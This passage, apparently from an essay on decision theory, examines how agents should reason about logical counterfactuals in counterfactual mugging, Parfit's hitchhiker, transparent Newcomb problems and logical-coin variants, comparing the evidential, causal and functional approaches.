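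Hebbar draws a diagram with an arrow from "does my algorithm pay?" to "I am in town", by way of the driver's prediction. In an ordinary causal diagram, everything downstream of the action lies in the future, so the agent can't have observed it yet. In the logical diagram, the traveller has already observed something downstream of his choice, so we must decide whether he keeps that observation when he supposes a different choice. There is also the question of whether to cut the incoming arrows at all, as Pearl's operation does. The traveller's verdict depends on both decisions:

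| | Keep observations downstream of the choice | Forget them |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows into the choice | Refuses to pay | Pays |
| Leave those arrows in place | Refuses to pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

A traveller who keeps the observation compares 999 for paying with 1,000 for refusing, since he is in town either way. One who forgets it compares 999 for paying with 0 for refusing. Cutting the arrows changes neither comparison.

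So if we want FDT to pay without a prior commitment, its *do* operation must include forgetting. Hebbar leaves open whether the operation should also cut the incoming arrows. This choice affects what the agent does in logical XOR blackmail, where it has proved that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. An agent that forgets but keeps the incoming arrows burns the money, while one that also cuts them does not. The agent that keeps them also seems more likely to cooperate with distant agents merely because they reason in similar ways.

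Forgetting achieves some of what the updateless theories achieved by choosing a whole policy in advance, but the agent forgets only what lies downstream of its algorithm. In the version of counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the digit doesn't depend on what the agent decides, so the agent still knows it. Hebbar's agent therefore refuses to pay Omega unless it adopts a further form of logical updatelessness.

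### Where the arrows come from

For this operation to work, the agent needs a diagram of which mathematical facts depend on which. Hebbar thinks the agent can find one the way statisticians look for causal diagrams, through *conditional independence*. Two effects of one cause are usually correlated until we learn the cause, whereas two separate causes of one effect usually become correlated only when we learn the effect. Such patterns are evidence of which way the arrows point, but they don't always settle it, because different diagrams can produce the same pattern. Hebbar accepts this, but expects real networks of facts to be rich enough to reveal most of the arrows.

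Independence is a matter of probability, though, and the facts in question are often ones that the agent already knows. If it is certain of two facts, its probabilities show no dependence between them. Hebbar considers three ways around this:

- The agent could return to an earlier state of its beliefs, before it knew the facts, and read the dependences from its probabilities at that time. Most models of belief have no procedure for this.
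- If the agent's beliefs come from logical induction, it could use the probabilities from an earlier stage of that process.
- It could do without probabilities and ask how much the reasons for the two facts have in common.

The last proposal adapts a measure from information theory. The *algorithmic mutual information* of two strings *X* and *Y* is

$$I(X;Y) = K(X) + K(Y) - K(X,Y)$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest program that prints the string or strings. It is large when a program that prints both can reuse much of the same code. Similarly, Hebbar counts two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share structure. Since an agent can be very confident of something without a proof, he would extend this to *heuristic arguments*, which support a conclusion without establishing it.

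This measure would work even for an agent that knows every fact involved. A reader objected that it detects only positive dependence, whereas in probability theory one event can make another less likely. The reply, which is correct, was that a proof of one fact can't make another fact harder to prove. But an agent in a prisoner's dilemma needs to know whether it is facing a process that copies its answer or one that reverses it. The measure alone can't distinguish the two, because both share much of their proof with the agent.

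Hebbar draws the diagram that seems right, checks it against the dependences and revises it until they match. He says that a proper formalisation would remove the first, intuitive step. The method also needs a restriction on learning. Suppose an experimenter wakes Sleeping Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember a previous waking. On waking, she might judge tails twice as likely as heads because it involves twice as many wakings. If she also reasons that her decision to bet settles two bets under tails, she will bet as though tails were four times as likely. To prevent this double counting, Hebbar's agent never updates its beliefs on observations and accounts for the second waking only when choosing its bets. But it does update on at least some of its own logical reasoning, so it must treat working out a sum differently from reading the answer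 on a calculator. Hebbar calls this distinction arbitrary and ugly.

### Changing the program instead

Hebbar shows that an agent that reasons from physical causes can also end up supposing something impossible if others can copy it. Someone runs a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each run can press a button. If at least two runs press it, the agent gets $1,000. If exactly one does, it loses $1. A causal agent that expects the other runs not to press concludes that pressing would lose it $1, so it doesn't press and gets nothing. It has supposed that exactly one run presses, which is impossible because the runs are identical. Hebbar admits that FDT also considers impossible cases, but finds this one much less reasonable.

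Some writers conclude that there is no fact about what an agent would have done or what would have followed. On this view, called *counterfactual nonrealism*, an agent that hasn't yet acted is simply unsure what it will do, and it can choose by material conditionals such as "if I take the $10, I get $10". An observer can't use these conditionals afterwards to judge whether the agent chose well, because anyone who knows that it took the $10 must also accept "if it took the $5, it got a million". Spurious proofs also remain a danger.

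An agent can avoid the contradiction by supposing that it has a different program. Consider a robot that has read its source code, turned left, and later confirmed that the code outputs "left". To ask what would have happened if it had turned right, it can suppose that it had different code and would have read that code, rather than suppose that the same code outputs "right". This supposition isn't contradictory, but it requires a different past, in which somebody wrote the other program.

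This change can spoil the comparison. Suppose the robot has often chosen between $10 on the left and $5 on the right, and has learned to go left. The most likely history in which a robot with this experience goes right might be a very unusual one, in which the right side now holds $100. The real robot would then expect $100 from going right, go right, and collect $5. Defenders of the approach answer that a history in which the unchanged program of a utility maximiser chooses the $5 would be even stranger. That may be true, but the robot's choice should depend on what is actually on its right. The cosmic ray example raised the same problem for EDT.

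### Erasing what the agent knows

Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* also replaces the agent's procedure *f* with another, *f*′, that gives the required answer. It makes this replacement everywhere the world depends on *f*, including in the predictor. Leong wants every option to belong to a consistent model of the world. If the agent's knowledge allows only one action, the agent should erase enough of that knowledge to make the others possible.

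In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent that sees the million is certain to take one box, so only one action is consistent with what it knows. If it erases its knowledge of the contents and of its own decision, two worlds are consistent: one where it sees the million and takes one box, and one where it finds no million and takes both boxes for $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better. But the predictor must still determine what a two-boxer would do if it saw the million, which it never does. Leong has the predictor give the agent's program an *input* that represents the full box, since a program can respond even to an input that describes an impossible situation.

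The same method solves the $5 and $10 problem. The agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability *p* and the $10 otherwise. Its expected winnings are 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*, which is highest when *p* is zero. The agent can't derive a spurious proof because it has forgotten what such a proof would rely on. Leong sees the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten its own action.

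Deciding what to erase is harder. In one of Leong's examples, an agent that takes one box can then choose $1,000 or $2,000, and an agent that takes both can then choose nothing or $10 million. If the agent erases the fact that it maximises utility, it no longer knows which of these later options it would choose, so neither first step has a definite value. Leong solves this case by comparing complete plans for all the choices, but there is no general rule for what to erase. A critic can fairly reply that such a rule would be as hard to find as a theory of logical counterfactuals. Hebbar's agent also needs to forget selectively, and Hebbar has no general procedure for it either.

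### Whether the material conditional is enough

Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, argues that an agent can deliberate without a special kind of "if". In one of his examples, Bob wants a hot shower in an Italian hotel. The right-hand tap is marked "c", which he takes to mean "cold", although it stands for *caldo*, "hot". He considers two worlds possible. In one he turns the left tap and gets hot water, and in the other he turns the right tap and gets cold. In both worlds, "if I turn the left tap, I get hot water" and "if I turn the right tap, I get cold" are true as material conditionals. He therefore turns the left tap, which is rational given his beliefs, and gets cold water.

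The example works because Bob thinks he might turn either tap. Bonanno requires a deliberating agent to consider each available action possible. So a material conditional about an action can't be true in every world the agent considers possible merely because the agent is sure it won't take that action. Many philosophers have independently held that people can't deliberate about a choice while already knowing what they will choose. Some allow that people can still predict their later choices. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Bonanno quotes, suggests viewing a future decision as one made by a different agent.

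A card game shows that this requirement isn't enough. From a deck numbered 1 to 3, Pete has drawn the 1 and Gus the 2. Pete can quit, or play and win if his card is higher. Zack sees only Gus's card, but he knows that Pete can see his own card and is certain that Pete wouldn't play if he knew he would lose. Zack concludes that if Pete plays, he will win. Jack sees both cards and concludes that if Pete plays, he will lose. When Pete quits, both material conditionals are true. Zack has good reason to believe his, but it would be bad advice for Pete because Zack reaches it by inferring Pete's card from the choice to play.

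Bonanno uses a second assumption to exclude such reasoning from the agent's own deliberation. If the agent thinks it might take one action in certain surroundings, it must also think it might take each of its other actions in those surroundings. When probabilities are involved, the surroundings must have the same probability whichever action the agent takes. This excludes "if I take both boxes, the opaque box will be empty" and "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate", the latter even when the opponent is an exact copy.

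With this assumption, Bonanno's formula gives the same results as Lewis's causal one, so his agent takes both boxes and defects against its copy. The material conditional alone doesn't produce these verdicts, because an agent that uses the same conditionals but considers only worlds in which its copy acts as it does will cooperate. Bonanno is right that an agent can manage without a special conditional, provided that it rules out none of its actions in advance and already knows what stays the same when it varies them. But an agent that can read its own source code needs something like erasure or the chicken rule to avoid ruling actions out, and evidential, causal and functional theorists disagree about what stays the same.

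## Whether a predictor's reward rule fixes the agent's counterfactual

Bonanno's agent can deliberate only if it already knows what stays the same when it varies its action. According to the imposition claim, a predictor that rewards the agent for what it *would* do determines, for the agent, what stays the same.

### Counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin

The pressure on the agent is greatest in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and now asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 after tails. The agent knew nothing about the game before the toss, so it could not have committed to paying in advance. Nesov also removes the usual reasons for generosity by stipulating that Omega tells the truth and never comes back, and that paying changes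 nothing else in the real world.

Let *a* be 1 if the agent pays when Omega asks and 0 if it refuses. The value of *a* before the toss, and its value once the coin has landed tails, are

$$V_{\text{before}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(10{,}000\,a) - \tfrac{1}{2}(100\,a) = 4{,}950\,a \qquad V_{\text{after}} = -100\,a$$

So a policy of paying is worth $4,950 before the toss, while actually paying after tails loses $100.

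In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can treat the forecast as one more fact about the past. That seems harder here. If the coin lands heads, Omega never asks for the $100, so there is no real action for its forecast to match. The $10,000 depends entirely on a claim about what the agent would have done. An agent that calls this claim meaningless, or evaluates it by a method that disagrees with Omega's, will be wrong about its winnings. It may seem to follow that anyone who wants the $10,000 must use Omega's counterfactual.

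### Running the procedure on an input

But Omega needs only a copy of the agent's decision procedure and an input, "the coin landed tails and Omega asks for $100". It runs the procedure on that input and reads the answer. This tells Omega a fact about a function, like the fact that squaring 12 gives 144, and it holds whether or not anyone asks for the money. In the formulas above, this fact is *a*. Evidential, causal and functional agents can all use *a* in their calculations, and they agree on what it means.

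Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that has a model of the world and uses it to build a "hypothetical" for each action, a picture of how things would look if it took that action. They compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, because they are tools the agent makes from its beliefs, not beliefs themselves. Omega's reward rule describes how Omega behaves, so the agent's belief about it belongs in the model. The three theories disagree about how to build hypotheticals from the model, and the reward rule doesn't specify how.

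The agent does need to know which input Omega uses. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and who never offers the agent a choice. Another reader replied that he would collect only if No-mega asked what he would do if he knew about No-mega, since otherwise he would have no reason to refuse. The same procedure can respond differently to Omega's request depending on whether its input includes knowledge of No-mega. The predictor therefore has to specify what the agent would know when choosing before "what you would do" is fully defined.

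A predictor's counterfactual also doesn't by itself favour any action, because Omega and No-mega can look up the same fact *a* and reward opposite answers. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − *p*), and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33.

Schwarz makes a similar point with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon has predicted what the agent would do *in Newcomb's problem* and has put the million in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes there. All three theories recommend taking both boxes in this case. A causal agent does so for the usual reason. An evidential agent does so because taking both is, if anything, evidence that it would also take both in Newcomb's problem. A functional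 agent does so because the demon predicted its answer to a different problem, so its answer to this one doesn't affect what is in the box. The causal agent leaves with $1,001,000 and the functional agent with $1,000, because the functional agent would have taken one box in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz concludes that we can't say which disposition pays better without knowing which problem an agent is more likely to meet.

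### Who pays Omega

If all the theories can use *a*, something else must explain why some agents pay after tails and others refuse. The six theories that MacDermott and colleagues distinguish give these values for paying, compared with refusing:

| Reading of "if" | Updateful | Updateless |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | −$100, refuses | +$4,950, pays |
| Causal | −$100, refuses | +$4,950, pays, if Omega examines the agent's finished rule |
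| Functional | −$100, refuses | +$4,950, pays |

The columns differ because they give heads different weights, *h*. Paying is worth 10,000*h* − 100(1 − *h*), which is positive whenever *h* is above about 1%. An updateful agent sets *h* to 0 because it has seen tails, while an updateless agent leaves it at one half. If *h* stays the same, changing the reading of "if" almost never changes the answer.

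The exception is in the causal row. If Omega runs a separate copy of the agent's source code, an updateless causal agent treats the copy's answer as fixed, as it does in the dilemma between copies. It counts the cost of paying after tails but no gain after heads, so paying has an expected value of −$50 and the agent refuses. It does this even though it knows exactly how Omega determines what it would do, because it doesn't treat Omega's answer as depending on its own.

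Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier version of the logical view, is a useful test because it combines the logical "if" with ordinary updating. In a forum discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, one participant argued that an agent following this theory refuses to pay because paying can't improve anything in the agent's actual situation. The agent would pay if its values also covered the branch that didn't happen, but another participant replied that changing an agent's values to get a different answer isn't interesting.

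In another game from the same discussion, the agent's choice does depend on how it reads "if". Omega tosses a coin and has the agent play a prisoner's dilemma against the version of itself that would have seen the other side. That version doesn't exist, but Omega knows what it would have chosen and pays the agent based on that choice. A timeless agent cooperates because its procedure determines both its own choice and Omega's forecast, and the forecast affects its real winnings. A causal agent defects because Omega has already made the forecast. Both agents know that their winnings depend on a choice nobody will ever make, and they agree about how Omega works it out.

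Running the procedure could change what an updateful agent should do in one way, by changing its beliefs about where it is. If Omega's simulation is detailed enough, an agent that hears the request can't tell whether it is the real agent after tails or the simulated one after heads. With one simulation, it might give each possibility a probability of one half. A causal agent that cares about the real agent's money then pays, because in the simulation its answer *causes* Omega to hand over $10,000. The expected gain is again $4,950. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that the coin really did land tails and that the agent knows it.

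### A full box that may never appear

In counterfactual mugging, the agent could have received Omega's input, since the coin could have landed either way. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher (2006), is a harder case for the reply. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would take both boxes never sees the million, yet the contents of the second box depend on what that agent would do if it saw the million.

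*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* discusses the same difficulty in Parfit's hitchhiker. A perfect driver never gives a lift to someone who wouldn't pay, so "this non-payer is in town" contradicts the description of the problem, and anything follows from a contradiction. We could avoid this by making the driver slightly unreliable. For example, the driver could draw a number from 1 to 10,000, give everyone a lift if it is 1, and otherwise predict perfectly. Then even if the number is 120, we can imagine that it was 1 and that the non-payer is in town. But an agent may have good reasons to act differently towards a driver who makes mistakes, so this may solve a different problem.

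The post instead separates the situation from the information that describes it:

1. List the possible situations (at the start, in town, still in the desert) and give each a number.
2. Let one part of the agent turn a sequence of observations into one of these numbers. What a traveller sees on arriving in town gives the number for "in town".
3. Let the other part of the agent, its decision algorithm, take a number and return an action.
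4. To find out what a non-payer would do in town, take the observations of a traveller who does get there, turn them into a number, and run the non-payer's algorithm on it.

The algorithm returns "don't pay". This is not a contradiction, because we suppose only that the non-payer's algorithm receives a certain number, not that he is in town. According to a later note in the post, updateless decision theory already works in much this way, since its policies include responses to observations the agent could never make.

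The method needs care when different observations lead to the same situation. A traveller might pay if he arrives by day but not if he arrives by night, so the predictor must specify which case it means. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* describes a more unusual complication. An agent that has until the evening to choose could resolve to take one box if the S&P 500 share index rises that day and both if it falls. If it sees a full box, it can infer that the index will probably rise and spend the day buying shares. The agent's choice depends on the stock market as well as on its procedure, so the predictor can't work it out by running the procedure alone. It must also forecast the closing price and include that in the input.

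The evidence for Omega's accuracy is also incomplete. As Arbital explains, Omega's record in this game covers only the people who saw a full box, all of whom took just that one. Some of those who saw an empty box indignantly insisted that they would have left the $1,000 if the box had been full, but nobody can check because they never faced that choice. The claim that their procedure returns "take both" on seeing the million is definite, but an observer must trust Omega's method or inspect the procedure to believe it.

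Agents that accept Omega's claim and use the logical "if" may still disagree about what to do. In Arbital's account, a timeless agent takes one box here without being updateless. Although it can see the million, it reasons that if its algorithm had answered "take both", the box would have been empty. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, an updateful functional agent takes both. The two agents differ in whether they keep what they have seen when they suppose a different answer, the same choice Hebbar identified for the hitchhiker. Setting aside what it has seen doesn't lead the timeless agent to pay in counterfactual mugging, because the coin doesn't depend on its answer.

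An evidential agent can also get the million if it commits itself to taking one box before it sees what the boxes contain. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out that the agent must understand the problem and have a way to commit itself by then.

### Three predictors with the same rule

If a reward rule imposed the predictor's counterfactual, evidential, causal and logical agents should all calculate expected utility the same way once they heard the rule, and their calculations should change if the predictor interpreted "would" differently. The following example, which is the author's own, tests both predictions.

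Three predictors play the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, with an opaque box. Each announces the same rule: "I have put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you would take only that box." But they differ in how they decide what the agent would do.

- The statistician looks up which of two equally large groups the agent was born into. In one group 90% of people take one box, and in the other 10% do. The statistician fills the box for everyone in the first group.
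- The modeller has a causal model, based on experiments, of how upbringing and mood affect people's choices. It sets the variable for "faces the boxes" in the model and sees which choice would result. The model contains nothing about how the agent reasons.
- The programmer runs the agent's code on a description of the problem. A fault that has nothing to do with the agent reverses the result 10% of the time.

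All three are right 90% of the time about people who take one box and 90% of the time about people who take both. The agent knows the predictor's method and believes that it is typical of the people the predictor has studied. It doesn't know its own group or what the modeller measured, and before deciding it gives the box a 50% chance of being full. Utility equals dollars, and each cell gives the expected utility of taking one box and then of taking both:

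| Predictor | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 900,000 / 101,000: one box | 500,000 / 501,000: both | 500,000 / 501,000: both |
| Modeller | 900,000 / 101,000: one box | 500,000 / 501,000: both | 500,000 / 501,000: both |
| Programmer | 900,000 / 101,000: one box | 500,000 / 501,000: both | 900,000 / 101,000: one box |

The statistician reads "would" as a conditional probability, the modeller as the result of an intervention, and the programmer as the output of a function. If agents had to adopt the predictor's reading, they would all take one box against the statistician, both against the modeller, and one against the programmer. None of the three columns shows this pattern. The evidential agent doesn't start reasoning causally when it faces the modeller, and the causal agent takes both boxes even when the predictor shares its reading of "would".

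The functional agent uses the same logical "if" with the programmer as it did with the statistician and the modeller, so the programmer has not imposed a counterfactual on it. Nothing the statistician and the modeller relied on depended on the answer its procedure gave, so supposing a different answer left the box as it was. The agent's answer changes when it meets the programmer because the box came to be full or empty in a different way.

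New information can change the evidential agent's answer too. If it learns which group it belongs to, it knows what the statistician has done, and its choice is no longer evidence about the box. It then takes both, still using conditional probability.

The functional agent may also be unsure of the predictor's method. Suppose it gives probability *w* to the modeller's model being detailed enough to reproduce the agent's reasoning, with the same 90% accuracy. One-boxing is then worth 900,000*w* + 500,000(1 − *w*), and two-boxing is worth 101,000*w* + 501,000(1 − *w*). One-boxing is better if *w* exceeds 0.00125, or one chance in 800. A functional agent therefore needs to be very confident that a predictor isn't running its procedure before it takes both boxes.

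### From nationality to simulation

The statistician resembles a predictor in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* who relies on Scots tending to take one box and the English both. MacAskill's other examples include a predictor who knows how the agent acted in the past, and one who paints the transparent box the agent's favourite colour. None of these predictors runs the agent's algorithm, and a predictor only needs to beat chance for a Newcomb problem to arise. MacAskill objects that FDT would therefore take both boxes in most versions of the problem, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

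Defenders of FDT can accept the verdict. A Scot who takes both boxes doesn't become English, so the prediction stays the same and the Scot is $1,000 richer. The complaint still has some force against the way people argue for FDT, because many who find one-boxing obviously right feel that way as soon as they hear about the predictor's record, before they know how the predictor works.

Pragmatic FDT gives a series of verdicts as the predictor becomes more capable:

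| Predictor | What a pragmatic functional agent does |
|---|---|
| Judges by nationality alone | Takes both, because its choice can't alter its nationality |
| A shrewd human with good instincts | Usually takes both, and the human usually foresees it |
| A simulator | Takes one, because the simulation does the same |
| A simulator that the agent can detect | Takes one when it is in the simulation and both when it is real |

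The agent would like to convey to the shrewd human that it will take one box if the human is perceptive enough to see that it will, and both otherwise. People who know each other well may be able to convey this, but it is hard to convey to a stranger. In the last row, the agent collects $1,001,000 because the box is filled in response to the simulation's answer and the real agent then takes both boxes.

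The verdict's two switches are less strange if we look at what the agent can gain at each stage, though they might seem to strengthen MacAskill's objection to sudden switches. The agent's answer has no effect on a record of its nationality but a large effect on a faithful simulation, and an agent that can recognise the simulation no longer has to give the same answer inside and outside it. All four predictors could announce the reward rule in the same words, so the switches can't come from the "would" in the rule.

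### Paying for the reading itself

A predictor might try to impose a counterfactual by rewarding agents for using it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that rewards only agents who follow "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the action that comes first in the alphabet. They call such problems unfair because the reward depends on how the agent decides, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what it expects the agent to choose. Fair or not, such a problem is as close as a reward rule can come to imposing a counterfactual. For example, Omega might give $1,000,000 to any agent that calculates with conditional probabilities, whatever it then chooses.

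A causal agent that hears about this offer before Omega examines it has a good reason to rewrite itself as an evidential agent, because doing so would cause the payment, provided that the change won't cost it more than a million later. If it hears about the offer after Omega has examined it, it has no such reason, because nothing it does now can bring the money. Omega's offer changes the value of being an evidential agent, just as the rules in the other problems change the value of taking one box or handing over $100. The causal agent has to use its existing causal counterfactual to work out that value and whether it is too late to get the money.

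## When the predictor must itself imagine an impossible world

With an ordinary coin, Omega can predict what the agent would do by running the agent's procedure on the input "the coin landed tails and Omega asks for $100". If Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin, the agent can check that fact and may find that the input is false.

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Omega says it has just calculated that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Even digits count as tails and odd digits as heads, so Omega asks for the usual $100. The next digit is 5, which is odd. If Omega played the game with that digit, Omega would be the one to pay, and it would have to decide what the agent would have done if the 10,001st digit had been even.

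Nesov uses a short program to show why Omega can't simply run the agent. Suppose the agent's rule is to hand over $100 if the digit is odd and nothing if it is even. The program calculates the digit, gets 5 and hands over the money. But Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the digit were even. Nesov's Omega therefore edits the program first, replacing the test "is the digit odd?" with the answer "no". The result is a different program, which contains no contradiction. It keeps its $100, so Omega pays nothing.

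### Three methods for Omega

This edit has to be made at a definite place in the program, but a program might work out the digit in several places, or in code so tangled that no single line tests for oddness. One commenter asked what Omega would do if the digit were replaced by the number 0, since it would have to work out how the agent would act if 0 were odd. Nesov thought that such an edit would be much harder but not different in kind. Another commenter asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. The answer depends on the method of calculation. Someone who multiplies digit by digit gets 38, but someone who works in binary never multiplies 3 by 3 and still gets 39.

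The reader who called the problem undefined in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* saw two ways to define it. Omega could lie about the digit to an agent that doesn't check, or it could ask what the agent would do if its check malfunctioned. The reader disliked the second option because the agent would have to doubt its own faculties. Someone else suggested looking separately at the part of the agent that works out the digit and the part that decides whether to pay, since Omega can verify each one independently.

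That suggestion led to the proposal that Omega compare "if the digit is even, the agent pays" with "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay" and believe whichever has the shorter proof. When the digit is odd, both statements follow by explosion, but a proof by explosion must first establish that the digit is odd, which may take a very long calculation. If the agent pays whenever its check returns "even", the first statement has a short proof.

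These methods can disagree about the same agent. Suppose the digit is odd and the agent always checks it. When Omega asks for the money, the agent pays if the check returns "even" and refuses if it returns "odd", because that result means Omega has lied.

| Omega's method | What Omega concludes | What Omega pays |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent on the message "the digit is even" | The check says "odd", so the agent refuses | $0 |
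| Edit the check to say "even", then run the agent | The agent pays | $10,000 |
| Use the shorter proof | The agent pays, provided that the digit is hard enough to work out | $10,000 |

A commenter under Nesov's post distinguished the first two methods. There is an objective answer to what the agent would do if Omega *told* it that the digit was even, because anyone can run its code on that message. But there is no objective answer to what the agent would do if the digit *were* even, so Omega's answer is more or less arbitrary and depends on how Omega works. An agent that knew in advance how Omega works, and stood to gain enough, would rewrite itself to get the answer it wanted. The commenter concluded that if such problems are allowed, an agent will sometimes want to replace its decision procedure, whichever one it has.

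This weakens the argument that an agent must accept a theory of impossible suppositions merely by accepting the problem. An agent that hears only "if the digit had been even" doesn't yet know what its winnings depend on. It finds out when it learns Omega's method. If Omega edits its own check, the agent can count on the $10,000 even if it thinks the edited run shows nothing about what would happen if pi were different.

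### When the digit is too easy

The shorter-proof method can treat similar agents differently. Suppose the shortest proof that the digit is odd takes 10,000 lines. For a simple agent, the proof that it pays when its check returns "even" takes 100 lines. Another agent also pays, but only after long deliberation, and the direct proof takes 50,000 lines. Omega predicts the simple agent correctly. For the deliberating agent, "it pays" and "it doesn't pay" both have proofs of about 10,000 lines that go through the contradiction, so a difference of a few symbols may determine whether it gets the money. One participant in the thread asked why an agent should suffer because the digit's parity happens to be easy to prove.

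The same participant suggested that a logical coin perhaps works only if it is harder to determine than the agent's behaviour. If the coin were whether 1 equals 1, a causal agent would have known the result in advance and had no reason to commit to paying, so it isn't clear that an updateless agent should pay either. This condition restricts the problem to simple agents and digits that are hard to compute, but it doesn't solve the problem for an agent that deliberates.

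A stricter test would require the proof that the agent pays to be *much* shorter than the proof of the digit's true parity before Omega believes it. At most one action can pass, because short proofs of both paying and not paying would combine into a short proof that the digit isn't even. But neither action passes for the deliberating agent, so Omega has no prediction to act on.

An agent that expects Omega to edit its check has another reason to pay. When the check returns "even", either the digit is even or Omega has tampered with the program. The agent might therefore be inside Omega's simulation, as it might after an ordinary coin toss, and its answer may bring the real agent $10,000. It is unsure whether its code has been edited, but it doesn't have to suppose that pi is different. This reasoning works only if Omega runs the edited program, because an Omega that merely compares proofs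 never puts the agent in a simulation.

### Seven suppositions in one problem

Scott Garrabrant separated the suppositions involved in *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging*, which appears under April 2016 in the forum index *Counterfactuals*. His logical coin is the first digit of a tower of five 2s:

$$2^{2^{2^{2^{2}}}} = 2^{65{,}536} \approx 2.0035 \times 10^{19{,}728}$$

The agent knows that the number has 19,729 digits and begins with a 2. Omega shows the agent its source code. According to the code, Omega calculates the first digit and, if it is even, asks the agent for $10. If the digit is odd, Omega predicts what the agent would do if the digit were even, and gives the agent $9 if it predicts that the agent would pay.

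To decide what to do, the agent has to make these suppositions:

1. *I pay.* The digit is still 2, and the agent loses $10.
2. *I refuse.* The digit is still 2, and the agent loses nothing. Since the agent is deterministic, it has to imagine something impossible either here or in the supposition that it pays.
3. *The first digit is odd.* The agent can't rely on Omega's source code to describe this world. The code says what Omega does after calculating an odd digit, but perhaps Omega wouldn't exist if arithmetic were different. The agent must imagine the odd world for itself, and if it finds no game there, it should probably refuse.
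4. *The first digit is even, as Omega imagines it from inside the odd world.* For that Omega, an even digit is the impossible case. Garrabrant assumes that Omega's supposition exactly reverses the agent's. Omega then arrives back at the actual world and sees what the agent really does there.
5. *I pay, in the odd world.* The agent gains $9.
6. *I refuse, in the odd world.* The agent gains nothing.
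7. *I don't know the first digit.* The agent asks how probable it would then find an even one, which tells it how much weight to give each world.

Omega makes only one of these suppositions. The agent must make the others by its own method, including the one that determines whether Omega exists in the odd world. The agent could not find them by reading all of Omega's code.

The agent has reason to care how Omega makes its supposition. If Omega imagines an even world in which the agent is unlike its actual self, paying in the actual world earns nothing in the odd world. This gives the agent a reason to find out whether its own supposition matches Omega's, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to abandon its own if the two differ.

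### Where the weight comes from

If *p* is the weight on the even world, a policy of paying is worth

$$EU(\text{pay}) = 9(1-p) - 10p = 9 - 19p$$

and refusing is worth nothing. The agent should pay if *p* is below 9/19, or about 47.4%.

Garrabrant takes *p* from Benford's law, under which the first digit in many collections of numbers of very different sizes is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so small digits are more common than large ones. The even digits 2, 4, 6 and 8 have probabilities of about 17.6%, 9.7%, 6.7% and 5.1%, for a total of about 39.11%.

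| How the agent sets *p* | *p* | Value of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benford's law | 39.11% | about +$1.57 | pay |
| Equal weights | 50% | −$0.50 | refuse |
| What it now knows | 100% | −$10 | refuse |

An agent can complete the first six suppositions and still not know which row to use. The agent can't learn this from either world, because an even digit is certain in the even world and an odd one is certain in the odd world. Omega predicts only what the agent would do, so the prediction doesn't help the agent decide how much to care about each world.

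The weight also affects how confident the agent must be that its supposition matches Omega's before it should pay. Let *v* be the probability that they match, and suppose that if they don't, Omega's prediction doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. With Benford's weights, paying is worth about 5.48*v* − 3.91, so the agent should refuse if it is less than about 71% confident of a match.

One commenter replied to Garrabrant that the problem should state the weights. In the commenter's example, the agent decides in one world whether to hand over $10, and the predictor decides in the other whether to give the agent $100. The commenter stipulated that the agent cares equally about both worlds, so it maximises the total and pays, for a total gain of $90. The same stipulation in Garrabrant's own problem would make the total from paying −$1, so the agent would refuse. Garrabrant agreed that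 a problem can stipulate equal weights, but said that otherwise nobody knows where they come from. An agent that meets Omega without warning has no such stipulation, so it still has to find its own weights.

Another reader suggested asking why Omega used this number. If the agent thinks that Omega might have used a digit of pi instead, with even and odd equally likely, *p* rises. Once the probability that Omega would have used pi exceeds about 76%, *p* passes 9/19, so the agent should refuse. The agent is then uncertain about Omega's habits rather than about arithmetic, and ordinary probability can handle that kind of uncertainty.

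Several participants in the 2012 thread preferred to treat the problem this way. One imagined an Omega that checks whether the 10¹⁰th digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5, and that chose these numbers for frivolous reasons involving fingers and letters of the alphabet. Another answered that if he could verify those reasons, he would treat the result as random with probability 0.3, even for the 10th digit.

If Omega looked up a digit before deciding whether to play, it could take money from such an agent every time. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that Omega's decision to run the game doesn't depend on the digit. Nesov also points out that if Omega picks the *position* of the digit at random, it can ask what the agent would do with the 10,000th digit instead of the 10,001st. Then nobody has to imagine that pi is different, and the problem is again one with an ordinary coin.

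### The argument for a fixed logical prior

If Omega's number isn't random in this way, an agent that wants to pay has to keep giving weight to a world that it has proved impossible. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* calls the source of such weights a *logical prior*, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent keeps using after it has learned which statements are true. The argument for having one concerns an AI that writes its own successor:

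1. An agent should do what it would have committed itself to doing.
2. We can treat making a commitment as writing a successor program, *P*, that will act for the agent.
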